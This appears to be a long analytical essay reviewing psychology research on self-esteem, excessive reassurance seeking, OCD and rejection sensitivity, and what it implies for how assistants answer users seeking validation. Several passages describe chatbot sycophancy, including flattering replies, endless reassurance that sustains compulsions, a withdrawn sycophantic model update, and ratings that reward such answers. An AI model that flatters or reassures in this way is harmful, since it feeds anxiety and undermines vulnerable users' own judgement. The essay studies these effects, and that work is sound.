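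In Wood's first experiment, 68 students wrote down their thoughts for four minutes. Half of them also told themselves "I am a lovable person" every 15 seconds, when a doorbell sounded. Among students with high self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence felt slightly better than those who did not. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated it felt worse. They wrote that they were unlovable about as often as they wrote that they were lovable, which may explain why. Wood proposes that when a statement is too far from what people believe, they argue against it.

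In the second experiment, 116 students thought about the same sentence. Some considered only how it was true of them, and others considered both how it was true and how it was not. Students with low self-esteem felt better when they could consider both. Permission to have doubts may have stopped them from treating each doubt as a failure.

The first experiment had only about 17 students in each combination of self-esteem and instruction, and a larger attempt to repeat it failed. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, randomly assigned about 225 people to repeat a positive statement or not. They found no difference in mood or momentary self-esteem, and the result did not depend on people's usual self-esteem. A second study, with 237 people, compared positive affirmations with writing about one's values and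 again found no difference in either outcome. Neither the claim that positive statements harm people with low self-esteem nor the claim that they help has been proven. Repeating a sentence to oneself on instruction is also only a rough model of being praised by someone else.

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, found that about a quarter of the praise adults gave children was inflated, and that adults gave more of it to children with low self-esteem. In their main experiment, 240 children made a drawing and then received no praise, modest praise ("beautiful") or inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful"). Next, they took a test of how willing they were to seek out challenges. Compared with modest praise, inflated praise made children with high self-esteem seek more challenge and those with low self-esteem seek less. The researchers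 explain this by proposing that inflated praise sets a high standard, which a confident child wants to show they can meet, while an insecure child may enjoy the compliment and then avoid any task that could prove it wrong.

This result depends heavily on a few children. Verkoeijen, Polak and Bouwmeester (2018), in *A Practical Illustration of Methods to Deal with Potential Outliers*, repeated the analysis using different rules for handling extreme cases. The original finding held in six of the 12 re-analyses. In five of those six, no cases counted as extreme, so the calculation was the same as the original. The sixth used a statistical method that gives extreme cases less weight. The effect disappeared in every re-analysis that removed any children, and removing just the three with the lowest self-esteem cut its size by 43%.

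Those three children are also the kind the hypothesis is about, so it isn't clear that they should be removed. The sample had very few children with truly low self-esteem, which makes the finding fragile but does not refute it. *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017) gives the finding some support. It followed 120 Dutch children and their parents and found that inflated praise predicted lower self-esteem later. The study did not assign parents a way of praising, so something else about the families could explain the link.

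There is no solid evidence that deserved praise harms adults who use an assistant. The findings on children give a weak reason to avoid inflated praise, particularly with people who doubt themselves. Inflated praise is in any case a form of sycophancy.

### Equal self-esteem, opposite choices

Suppose Dana and Ruth both score 20 on the 40-point self-esteem scale that Giesler and colleagues used. Dana thinks little of her abilities but sees herself as a loyal friend whom others take for granted, so response V matches her view of herself. Ruth believes that she overreacts and drives people away, so response C matches hers. They choose opposite responses, much as the two halves of the low self-esteem group did, so a developer who knew only their score could not predict either choice.

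Working backwards from the choice is no more reliable. Take a population in which 70% have high self-esteem and 30% low, and apply the rates from the profile experiment, where 25% and 64% chose the unfavourable profile. The share of people choosing it would be

$$0.70 \times 0.25 + 0.30 \times 0.64 \approx 0.37,$$

and people with high self-esteem would account for 0.175 of that 0.37, or nearly half. The figures are rough, because the experiment recruited people from the top and bottom of the scale and left out the middle. Still, someone who picks criticism may be secure enough to want it for its usefulness, or may be looking for confirmation of a low opinion of themselves.

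These two people might need different things from the same answer. C criticises the decision and asks whether the user told the friend about the hurt. A secure user can take that as advice and phone the friend. Ruth may read only "out of proportion" and conclude again that she is the problem. Giesler and colleagues argue that seeking confirmation of such a belief can prolong depression. Among other evidence, they cite a study of mildly depressed students in which those who wanted more negative feedback from a roommate at mid-semester tended to face rejection from that roommate at the end of the semester. This fits their argument, but the roommates may have been reacting to other things about the students.

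Replacing C with V for everyone like Ruth would not obviously help. Giesler and colleagues describe earlier work in which depressed students who received favourable evaluations then looked harder for unfavourable information about themselves. They suggest that therapy may work partly by making people less certain of their negative self-view, so that the wish to hear something good has more influence.

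Wood advises keeping self-statements specific and hard to dispute, so "I choose good gifts for people" is safer than "I'm a generous person." An assistant could do the same for Ruth by telling her that it was considerate to ask whether she had been fair to her friend. She could accept that without believing that she was right to end the friendship, or that she is a good friend in general.

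## Seeking reassurance

People who think badly of themselves may choose criticism over praise and still repeatedly ask those close to them whether they care. Psychologists call this repeated asking excessive reassurance seeking. *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022) uses a standard definition: a fairly stable tendency to keep seeking assurance that one is lovable and worthy, whether or not others have already given it. A user who has fallen out with a friend and asks once whether the friend still cares may just want an opinion, but one who gets a clear answer and asks again an hour later and again the next day fits the definition.

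Researchers usually measure reassurance seeking with a four-item subscale of the Depressive Interpersonal Relationships Inventory, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner and his colleagues developed. People answer each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and their score is the average. Some items are about seeking reassurance, such as whether they often ask people close to them how those people truly feel about them. Others are about how those people react, such as whether they sometimes get fed up with the questions. In Evraire and colleagues' sample of couples, women averaged 2.5 and men 1.9.

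Because some items are about other people's responses, someone with an irritable partner will score higher than someone who asks for reassurance just as often but has a patient partner. Part of any correlation between this scale and rejection therefore comes from the questions themselves.

### How asking can drive people away

James Coyne proposed in 1976 that depressed people can bring about the rejection they fear, and Joiner later developed the part of the theory about reassurance. Suppose a mildly depressed woman notices that her boyfriend is quiet at dinner and wonders whether he still loves her. She asks, and he says he does. She feels better for a while, but then suspects he said it out of pity or to end the conversation, so she asks again. He answers kindly the first few times, but eventually he gets tired of the questions and snaps at her or starts to avoid her.

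She now has real grounds for her doubt. In the last steps of the theory, as Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner (2007) describe them, people rejected in this way feel they have lost support, and their depression gets worse. The woman is then more likely to doubt her boyfriend and ask again.

The loop depends on her disbelief, since a woman who accepted the first answer would have no reason to repeat the question. Self-verification offers one explanation, because "I love you" contradicts what she thinks of herself. Another is that an answer given on request is weak evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that he no longer loves her. He would say yes 99% of the time if he did love her and 90% of the time if he did not. By Bayes' rule, his yes should lower her doubt only to

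$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.99} \approx 0.28.$$

An unprompted affectionate message would be better evidence that he still loved her, because a man who had stopped loving her would be less likely to send one.

### Correlations and diaries

*Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (Starr and Davila, 2008) pooled the research on this theory. Reassurance seeking had a correlation of 0.32 with depression measured at the same time, across 38 studies with 6,973 people, and of 0.14 with rejection, across 16 studies. Squaring these correlations shows that reassurance seeking shares about 10% of its variation with depression and 2% with rejection. Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues (2020) combined 102 studies and found that depression was moderately related both to reassurance seeking and to seeking negative feedback, so a link with one habit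 does not rule out a link with the other.

Seeking reassurance correlated more strongly with rejection when the people who sought it reported the rejection themselves than when someone else did. They may know things that an outside informant does not, but a depressed person may also see rejection where there is little.

Because these studies measured everything at about the same time, they cannot show what came first. Asking for reassurance might lead to depression, depression might lead to asking, or a cold partner might cause both. The studies also compare different people, whereas Coyne's theory is about what happens to one person over time. *Hello Darkness, My Old Friend* (Kristensen, Urke and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for research on loneliness and depression, where most studies compare lonelier people with less lonely ones and so cannot show what happens when someone is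 lonelier than usual.

A diary study by Evraire and colleagues comes closer. They recruited 110 heterosexual couples living together in London, Ontario. At the end of each day for two weeks, both partners separately reported how much reassurance they had sought from the other, whether this had irritated the other, and how much they trusted the other. The researchers averaged the two answers about reassurance and tested whether the average predicted trust the next day, allowing for depression and for trust on the day of the report.

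The results depended on sex, attachment anxiety (worry about being abandoned or not loved enough) and attachment avoidance (discomfort with closeness). The table gives the change in trust, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point of reassurance seeking the day before. "High" means one standard deviation above average.

| Who sought reassurance | Whose trust changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Women high in attachment anxiety | Their own | −0.08 |
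| Men high in attachment avoidance | Their own | −0.12 |
| Men high in attachment avoidance | Their partner's | +0.10 |
| Men whose partner was high in attachment anxiety | Their partner's | +0.11 |

Two of these results fit the idea that asking for reassurance can leave a person less secure. But the study found no support for the claim that partners tire of being asked, since reassurance seeking by people high in attachment anxiety did not lower their partners' trust. In two cases the partner's trust went up. A woman whose boyfriend rarely shows that he needs her may be pleased when he asks whether she cares.

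All four effects are small, and the researchers had not predicted either increase. They tested many combinations of sex and attachment, so some results may be due to chance. The couples were also mostly happy, with average trust of 6.5 out of 7, and sought little reassurance from each other on a typical day.

Other studies also suggest that the consequences vary. Evraire and colleagues describe an earlier diary study in which women high in attachment anxiety felt worse the day after seeking reassurance, while other women felt better. In *Interpersonal stress generation among young adolescents*, Kuroda (2023) surveyed 198 pupils at a Japanese school and found that those who sought more reassurance had more bad experiences with their peers but also more good ones. Asking friends whether they care may both start quarrels and bring people closer.

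### Relief that rewards the asking

Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and health anxiety explains repeated asking in a way that doesn't involve rejection. People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and perform compulsions to reduce the distress. They may ask whether the door is locked, whether they could have hit someone with the car, or whether a thought makes them a bad person. People with health anxiety ask whether a pain or a lump means serious illness. In both conditions, people want to feel certain that they or others are safe.

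*A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* (Christensen and Haynos, 2020) describes the mechanism of reassurance seeking as negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. For example, a man who fears he left the stove on asks his wife, she says it is off, and his anxiety drops. The relief makes him more likely to ask the next time he is afraid.

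The answer also stops him from learning that he did not need it, because when the house does not burn down, he can credit having asked. In *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, Haciomeroglu (2020) writes that the relief is temporary and that, over time, reassurance helps to maintain the symptoms by preventing people from finding out that their fears are wrong.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, all of whom sought reassurance excessively. Both groups said their doubts soon returned. One woman would leave a doctor's appointment relieved, then think of something she should have asked and decide she needed another appointment.

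Seven of those with OCD also wanted to pass on responsibility. One woman who was unsure whether she had turned off the bathroom taps would pretend that a tap was doing something strange so that someone would come and look. The other person would then be the last to have looked at it, so a flood would not be her fault.

All ten people with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. Relief therefore doesn't explain why the other half kept asking, unless occasional relief is enough to maintain the habit. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) cites a 2016 study that found a similar difference. After checking their symptoms online, people with high health anxiety felt more anxious, while people with low health anxiety felt more relieved.

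### Withholding the answer but not the support

The main psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. Patients deliberately face what frightens them and resist their compulsions, including asking for reassurance. Someone who fears infection might touch a door handle and then not ask whether it was safe. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) cites meta-analyses that found large effects on symptoms. These results are for the whole treatment, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from withholding reassurance.

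Therapists have often told relatives to refuse or ignore requests for reassurance. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare this to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively. Their interviewees became more afraid when others refused to reassure them, and some felt angry or abandoned. Most kept asking or found someone else to ask. Haciomeroglu describes a study in which reassurance increased the urge to ask again, but people with OCD reported a greater urge when they did not get it. Refusal alone may therefore fail because, like reassurance, it can increase the urge to ask again.

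Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping patients to seek support, meaning encouragement or help in coping with distress, instead of reassurance. If a man asks whether he hit a cyclist on the way home, "No, you would have noticed" is reassurance. A supportive reply would be "I can see how frightened you are, and I'll sit with you until it eases", which validates his fear without telling him whether he hit anyone.

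People who seek reassurance may find this change difficult. Seven of the ten interviewees with health anxiety could not recall seeking support for it, and five of those seven saw no difference between support and reassurance. This approach also has far less evidence behind it than exposure treatment as a whole. Halldorsson and Salkovskis point to a pilot study in which partners gave patients the kind of support they wanted but no reassurance. Without larger controlled trials, it is unclear whether adding support works better than only withholding reassurance.

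Therapists also teach patients to delay asking for reassurance. Karr (2026), a psychologist who treats OCD, has clients set a timer for five minutes when they feel the urge to ask, and gradually increase the delay. He also has them answer a fear with "maybe that will happen, maybe not". For children, he recommends a programme that teaches parents to make more supportive statements and to stop helping the child avoid anxiety.

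### A source that never tires

The other person's fatigue has opposite effects in the two theories. In Coyne's, it leads to rejection and causes much of the harm. In the theory about relief, it can do some good, because a tired relative may eventually stop answering. A chatbot can keep answering without tiring. If Coyne is right, people who take their doubts to a chatbot may protect their relationships and be better off. If the relief causes the harm, the chatbot may make things worse, because it keeps providing relief when a relative might have stopped.

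A simple calculation suggests who would be most affected. Let $q$ be the chance that someone wants to ask again after an answer, and let $c$ be the chance that the other person then refuses. If both stay the same throughout and a refusal ends the matter, the average number of answers is

$$N = \frac{1}{1 - q(1-c)}.$$

Suppose a friend refuses 30% of the time. A person with $q = 0.5$ gets about 1.5 answers on average, and a person with $q = 0.9$ gets about 2.7. With a chatbot that never refuses, the averages rise to 2 and 10. The first person gets only about half an answer more, while the second gets nearly four times as many. Real people often find another source after a refusal, so the formula probably exaggerates the difference.

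A chatbot also removes some reasons not to ask for reassurance. Haciomeroglu cites interviews in which people said they stopped asking partly because they feared being embarrassed or angering the other person. According to Karr, one study found that people tended to turn to other people when they wanted emotional support and to the internet when they felt ashamed or feared judgement.

People sought reassurance online before chatbots existed, and other people patiently gave it. *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum*, a 2025 study of an OCD forum, found that posts that seemed to seek reassurance typically drew reassuring or clarifying replies. Zaboski and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from earlier sources in how quickly, confidently and specifically they answer, and in how often a person can repeat or rephrase the question. They also write that no study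 has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with the learning that exposure treatment depends on.

The available evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 Reddit posts about OCD and AI. Of these, 31 described compulsions that involved AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or asking the AI to make decisions. One person wrote that their friends probably thought they were getting better, because they now sent their worries to ChatGPT instead. This may have spared the friends, but it also hid the problem from people who might have helped. Another said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral.

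Barkhuff chose the posts by keyword and coded them alone, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 adults with OCD in 2024 for *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. Participants felt that AI could not replicate the empathy and reassurance they got from clinicians.

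*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one person, Hailey, a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, changed them and asked "How about now?" She also uploaded messages from a man she was dating and asked whether he was losing interest. While waiting to hear from graduate schools or going through a breakup, she used ChatGPT several times a day. She felt more confident at first, but over time she trusted her own judgement less.

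Armstrong writes that there was "no stopping point", because ChatGPT, unlike Hailey's friends and family, never tired of her questions. The report can't show that ChatGPT caused the loss of confidence, because Hailey had doubted herself and sought reassurance from others long before she used it, and because Armstrong relied on clinical observation and Hailey's account.

Hailey also kept doubting the answers. She knew that chatbots tend to flatter, told ChatGPT not to "sugarcoat" its replies, and still asked "Are you just saying that?" A reply seemed more credible to her when it opened with a warning that it would be hard to read. As in the calculation about the boyfriend, if an assistant would tell almost anyone that their email is fine, hearing it gives Hailey little reason to stop worrying. Sycophancy could therefore encourage users to keep asking by making each reassurance less informative.

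In the bachelor's thesis *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) gave four models Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance and graded the replies for features likely to encourage or interrupt the cycle of reassurance-seeking. All four models often encouraged it. Gemma and Qwen, which anyone can download, more often gave immediate and very confident reassurance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 set limits more often but also frequently kept the user talking. Wang based the grades on a theory of what maintains anxiety and did not measure how such replies affected readers.

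Users' ratings would be a poor guide to this problem. The man who fears that he hit a cyclist would probably prefer "You definitely didn't" to a reply that helps him tolerate the doubt. If he gives a thumbs-up to ten such answers in one evening, the training data will contain ten successes and no record that the doubt returned after each of the first nine.

Barkhuff suggests that assistants could decline to answer a question that a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. One of the Reddit users reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their requests for reassurance. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations can recognise repetition only within the current one. An assistant could also wrongly refuse someone whose symptom is new and needs attention.

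Zaboski and colleagues propose that patients themselves instruct the assistant to decline reassurance, alongside gradual limits such as one question with no follow-up. They say these ideas are untested and have weaknesses. Models do not always follow such instructions, and a distressed patient can open a new session without them. Some patients might also develop a new compulsion to check that the assistant still declines.

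## Expecting rejection

When an assistant declines to repeat a reassurance, some users may feel rejected, while others may not mind. *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships* (Downey and Feldman, 1996) calls people rejection sensitive if they anxiously expect rejection, readily perceive it and overreact to it.

Downey and Feldman propose that a child whose parents often reject requests for comfort or help learns to expect rejection from other people, and to care a great deal about avoiding it. As an adult, this person watches for signs of rejection and finds them in small or ambiguous events, such as a late reply. They may then become angry, despondent or jealous, or stop supporting the other person. Downey and Feldman's earlier research had found more rejection sensitivity among people who experienced family violence or rejection as children.

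### Concern multiplied by expectation

Downey and Feldman's Rejection Sensitivity Questionnaire (RSQ) describes 18 situations in which someone makes a request, such as asking a friend for a big favour. For each one, people rate how concerned they would be about the answer and how likely the other person would be to accept, both from 1 to 6. The score for a situation is

$$\text{concern} \times (7 - \text{expected acceptance}).$$

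The subtraction turns expected acceptance into expected rejection. The overall score is the average across the 18 situations, so it can range from 1 to 36.

Suppose Dana imagines asking a friend for a big favour. She rates her concern at 5 and the chance of a yes at 2, which gives $5 \times (7 - 2) = 25$. Imran rates his concern at 2 and the chance of a yes at 5, which gives $2 \times (7 - 5) = 4$.

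The questionnaire includes both ratings because concern and expectation did not reliably go together in pilot interviews. Some students were anxious about inviting their parents to an important occasion but did not expect them to refuse. Multiplying the ratings gives the highest scores to people who are both anxious about rejection and expect it.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Someone who is very concerned (5) but expects a yes (5) scores 10, and so does someone who hardly cares (2) but expects a no (2). The average in Downey and Feldman's first sample of 584 students was 9.66, so an ordinary score could come from either pattern. The standard deviation was about 3, and the highest score was 23.5. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.78 between two tests taken four months apart.

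### A stranger who does not come back

To test whether high scorers perceive rejection more readily, Downey and Feldman invited 47 of the students to a supposed study of first impressions. Each student had a pleasant ten-minute conversation with a stranger of the opposite sex, who was secretly working for the researchers, and expected a second conversation. The experimenter then told half of the students that the stranger did not want to continue, and the other half that there was not enough time.

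The students rated their mood before the conversation and after this news, on a scale from 0 to 3. Among those who heard that time had run out, feelings of rejection fell slightly, whatever their RSQ score. Among those who heard that the stranger did not want to continue, feelings of rejection rose more in students with higher scores, by about 0.06 for each RSQ point. The rise was therefore about a third of a point larger for a student one standard deviation above the average RSQ score than for a student one standard deviation below it. Anxiety, anger and depression did not show this pattern.

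The students' explanations differed too. One highly sensitive student worried about having bored the stranger, while a less sensitive one thought the stranger might have been in a rush.

Being told that someone does not want to continue a conversation is less ambiguous than Downey and Feldman suggest. That person has arguably rejected you, and only the reason is unclear. The experiment therefore suggests that sensitive people take an unexplained withdrawal harder than others do. It is weaker evidence that they see rejection where there is none. It also had only about two dozen people in each group.

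A second study supports the claim about interpretation. Downey and Feldman followed 73 students who started a new relationship after completing the RSQ. About four months later, those with higher scores were more likely to say that if their partner were cool and distant, they would feel the partner was hurting them on purpose (a correlation of 0.39). The partner's behaviour could not have caused the scores, because the relationship had not yet begun. Differences in self-esteem or attachment style did not account for the result.

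### From expectation to breakup

Expecting rejection may help cause it. Downey and Feldman also surveyed 80 dating couples and found that rejection-sensitive people were more likely to believe that their partner wanted to leave, however committed the partner claimed to be. Their partners were less satisfied than other people's partners, and described sensitive men as more jealous and sensitive women as more hostile and less emotionally supportive.

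*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy in Close Relationships* (1998) followed couples who kept daily diaries. Couples were more likely to break up if either partner was highly sensitive to rejection. After a conflict, the partners of highly sensitive women were more rejecting than those of less sensitive women. In a laboratory study, the women's negative behaviour while discussing a conflict helped to explain their partners' later rejection. The researchers found no such process for men, so the self-fulfilling prophecy explains the breakups of sensitive women better than those of sensitive men.

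As in Coyne's theory of depression, people drive their partner away, but here they do it through hostility rather than repeated questions.

Rejection sensitivity is also related to poorer mental health. In *Associations between rejection sensitivity and mental health outcomes* (2017), Gao, Assink and colleagues pooled 75 studies and found correlations of 0.33 with depression, 0.41 with anxiety and 0.39 with loneliness. They found signs of publication bias, but the correlations remained moderate after they corrected for it.

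The links can weaken with time. Gao and colleagues describe a study of Australian adolescents in which the correlation with depression fell from 0.44 to 0.24 over 14 months, while that with loneliness fell only from 0.39 to 0.32. Frommelt and colleagues (2025) note that 12 of the pooled studies followed people over time, and suggest that rejection sensitivity may come before the symptoms. That is possible, but a correlation with later loneliness is weak evidence for it, because people who were lonely at the start may have stayed lonely.

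### Three traits that overlap

Attachment anxiety and reassurance seeking can look much like rejection sensitivity, but researchers measure them with different questions. The table gives a sample question for each, and an example of how someone who scores high might react to a friend who forgot their birthday.

| Trait | What researchers ask about | Possible reaction to the missed birthday |
|---|---|---|
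| Rejection sensitivity | How much a refusal would concern someone, and how likely they think it is | Decides that the friend did it on purpose and ends the friendship |
| Attachment anxiety | Whether someone worries that a partner cares less than they do | Fears losing the friend and tries to get closer |
| Excessive reassurance seeking | Whether someone often asks people close to them how they truly feel | Keeps asking whether the friend still cares |

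In Downey and Feldman's larger student sample, the RSQ correlated at 0.24 with anxious attachment and 0.17 with avoidant attachment, so it shares only about 6% of its variation with anxious attachment. The true link may be stronger, because students rated their attachment by how well a single short description fitted them, which is a crude measure.

Attachment anxiety overlaps with reassurance seeking partly because of how researchers measure it. A common attachment questionnaire includes a statement about needing a lot of reassurance of a partner's love. A person who agrees with it scores higher on attachment anxiety even if they never ask for reassurance.

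The relationship between rejection sensitivity and reassurance seeking is less obvious. People who expect rejection might ask for reassurance constantly, or avoid asking because they dread the answer. One of the RSQ's 18 risky situations is asking a partner "do you really love me?" Rejection sensitivity correlates with depression about as strongly as reassurance seeking did in *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection*, but the correlation between the two traits could still mathematically be anywhere from about −0.79 to 1.

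A developer therefore can't treat the three traits as one "need for validation". An assistant that stops answering might help a person who keeps asking for validation, but a person who expects rejection might take the silence as proof of rejection.

### Anxious attachment and ChatGPT

Research on chatbot users has mostly measured attachment anxiety. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Participants completed a 12-item attachment questionnaire and rated 11 statements about their experience with ChatGPT.

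The table shows how strongly each attachment dimension predicted the answers, after adjusting for age, gender and frequency of use. The figures are standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Experience with ChatGPT | Attachment anxiety | Attachment avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement, such as feeling understood | 0.43* | 0.01 |
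| Trust in the accuracy of its information | 0.27* | −0.15* |
| Feeling more capable or efficient | 0.13* | −0.17* |
| Changes in writing, learning or communication | 0.19* | 0.03 |
| Worry about relying on it too heavily | 0.18 | 0.02 |

About 39% of participants found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and those high in attachment anxiety were more likely to say so. Wang and colleagues describe anxiously attached users as a vulnerable group, partly because they engaged with and trusted ChatGPT more but were no more concerned about depending on it.

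The evidence for that last point is weak. The coefficient for worry is positive, but the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.39, so anxiously attached users could be no more worried than others or considerably more worried. The researchers measured worry with a single statement about relying on ChatGPT for tasks, and someone can be relaxed about using it for homework but uneasy about needing it after a breakup. They also measured trust with a single statement, about accurate information, so the result does not show whether anxious users trust ChatGPT's sympathy or praise.

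Wang and colleagues then analysed 19,930 short messages from the 105 participants with usable chat histories. A program counted words in categories such as emotion and time. Participants high in attachment anxiety did not send more messages, but they used more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31), more words such as "I" and "my" (0.28) and more language about the future (0.28).

These are average differences, and even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation between people. Any one of them alone would be a poor basis for inferring a user's attachment anxiety from text to personalize responses.

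The researchers read 100 messages from ten users high in attachment anxiety and 100 from ten high in avoidance. Most of the messages asked for technical or homework help (59% of the anxious users' messages and 77% of the avoidant users'). Self-expression, which ranged from requests for cartoon portraits to messages about heartbreak, made up 13% and 7%. One anxious user asked ChatGPT, "Can you please love me?" With only ten people in each group, one or two unhappy users could account for the difference in self-expression.

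### Problematic use

Emotional engagement with an assistant may be harmless, so other researchers have looked for signs of addiction. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 504 Chinese adults with an average age of about 22. Their measure of problematic use included a statement about trying to cut down and failing. Attachment anxiety correlated at 0.48 with problematic use and at 0.50 with emotional attachment to the AI.

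After Heng and Zhang accounted for emotional attachment, attachment anxiety still predicted problematic use among people who strongly tended to see AI as humanlike, but not among those who rarely did. This might explain why some anxious people use a chatbot as a tool while others come to depend on it.

Heng and Zhang argue that attachment anxiety leads people to become attached to the AI, which then leads to problematic use. But emotional attachment and problematic use correlated at 0.80, so the two questionnaires may largely measure the same thing. The survey also measured all the variables at one time. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) describes this pattern as a group of related variables, "not a demonstrated developmental sequence".

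In an undergraduate project at Florida State University, Emma Sag and Michael Irias measured rejection sensitivity itself. Their poster, *Companionship Without Commitment*, reports that they gave students the RSQ and then asked them every day for three weeks how long they had spent with an AI chatbot. The correlation between RSQ score and time spent was 0.17, which was not significant.

This is weak evidence that no link exists. The reported p-value of 0.217 implies about 55 participants, and with so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.42. The poster also reports a correlation of 0.20 between attachment anxiety and use, with a p-value of 0.901. These two figures are inconsistent, so at least one is probably a misprint. Time is also a limited measure, because a sensitive user might talk to a chatbot for only ten minutes a day but use all of that time to seek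 reassurance about their friendships.

Questionnaires about human relationships may also miss how people feel about the AI, since a user might worry constantly about a partner and not at all about ChatGPT, or the reverse. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) describes a scale by Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio that measures attachment anxiety towards AI, meaning a need for emotional reassurance from it and a fear that its responses will be inadequate.

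### How a sensitive user might read response B

Suppose Dana, who has a high RSQ score, sends the birthday message. She has already concluded that her friend forgot because she doesn't matter to them. Response B validates her hurt and then asks about the friend's week. Imran would probably take this as an ordinary question, but Dana might take it to mean that the assistant sides with the friend and thinks she overreacted.

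If so, she would choose V, and the training data would record only that preference. A developer could not tell from it whether she wanted endorsement or rejected B only because she read it as criticism. V would also encourage her to keep treating an ambiguous event as deliberate, which is the first step in the problem Downey and Feldman's theory describes.

A different wording might avoid the misreading, for example: "Being forgotten hurts, whatever the reason was. Do you know if anything was going on for your friend that week?" The first sentence makes clear that her hurt doesn't depend on the answer. Whether this would work with highly sensitive users is unknown.

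*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (2026), a clinical audit, describes patients who found a chatbot's responses dismissive or invalidating and felt more isolated or distressed afterwards. Three patients reported that their suicidal thoughts got worse after they talked to a chatbot. The audit suggests that anxiety and depression may have made the replies seem more rejecting than they were. This is plausible, but some of the replies may really have been dismissive.

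Sensitive people may also react to advice with less regard to how relevant it is to them. In a doctoral dissertation, Jackson (2004) studied how people reacted to advice from a "partner" on matters of varying relevance to them. The reactions of people low in rejection sensitivity depended on relevance, while highly sensitive people reacted similarly regardless. If the same is true of advice from an assistant, Dana might react to a remark about her choice of birthday restaurant much as she would to a remark about her friendships.

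There is also good reason to doubt that Dana would feel rejected by B. Downey and Feldman's theory is mainly about people whose acceptance matters, and an assistant may not count as one of them. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT. The students described it as a safe place to express feelings, and one said it "never makes me feel disappointed". But none described themselves as anxiously attached, so the interviews left out the people most likely to feel differently. Users might also feel safe with an assistant mainly because it usually agrees with them, in which case its first challenge could shock them.

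### The effect that surveys do not measure

Researchers have drawn different advice from the link between attachment anxiety and AI use. Waseda University suggests that chatbots for therapy or loneliness could give more empathetic responses to users with high attachment anxiety. Wang and colleagues recommend that assistants keep validating these users' feelings but set boundaries when a conversation turns emotional, encourage contact with other people and put honesty before affirmation. Their survey results do not show whether either approach would help.

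Let $W$ be a user's welfare, $x$ the amount of validation they receive and $R$ their rejection sensitivity. A simple model is

$$W = a + bx + cR + dxR.$$

In this model, one more unit of validation changes the user's welfare by $b + dR$. Validation does more good, or less harm, to sensitive users than to others if $d$ is positive, and the opposite if $d$ is negative. The correlations with depression and loneliness bear on $c$, which describes how sensitive people fare when they receive no validation, and the chatbot surveys describe how people with a given trait use AI. Neither kind of study estimates $b$ or $d$.

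The chatbot studies did not measure how much validation each user received, which researchers would need to know. About half of the replies in the chat histories that Wang and colleagues collected came from GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew. But the researchers analysed only what users wrote, so they could not compare users who received much affirmation with those who received little.

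Users who are having a bad week may both seek more validation and feel worse, so an assistant could appear to harm the people it was comforting. Users with supportive friends may also ask an assistant for little validation and be happier for other reasons. To estimate the effect of validation on rejection-sensitive users, researchers would have to assign it at random and compare people with high and low scores on the Rejection Sensitivity Questionnaire (RSQ).

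One experiment suggests that insecure people can benefit from another kind of affirmation. In *Rewriting the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Social Rejection*, insecure participants felt more secure in their relationships after a 15-minute self-affirmation exercise, and experimenters rated their social behaviour as better. The improvements lasted up to four weeks. But people usually write about their own values in these exercises, and nobody tells them they are right about a friend, so the result is not evidence that Dana would be better off with V.

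## How far users differ in the responses they choose

Dana, Imran and Ruth are invented users with fixed rankings of the three birthday responses. A real user might want V after a quarrel with a friend and C for a cover letter, or pick V today and B tomorrow. A developer needs to know how much users' choices differ, and whether the differences last, before deciding whether to treat users differently.

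### Three sources of variation

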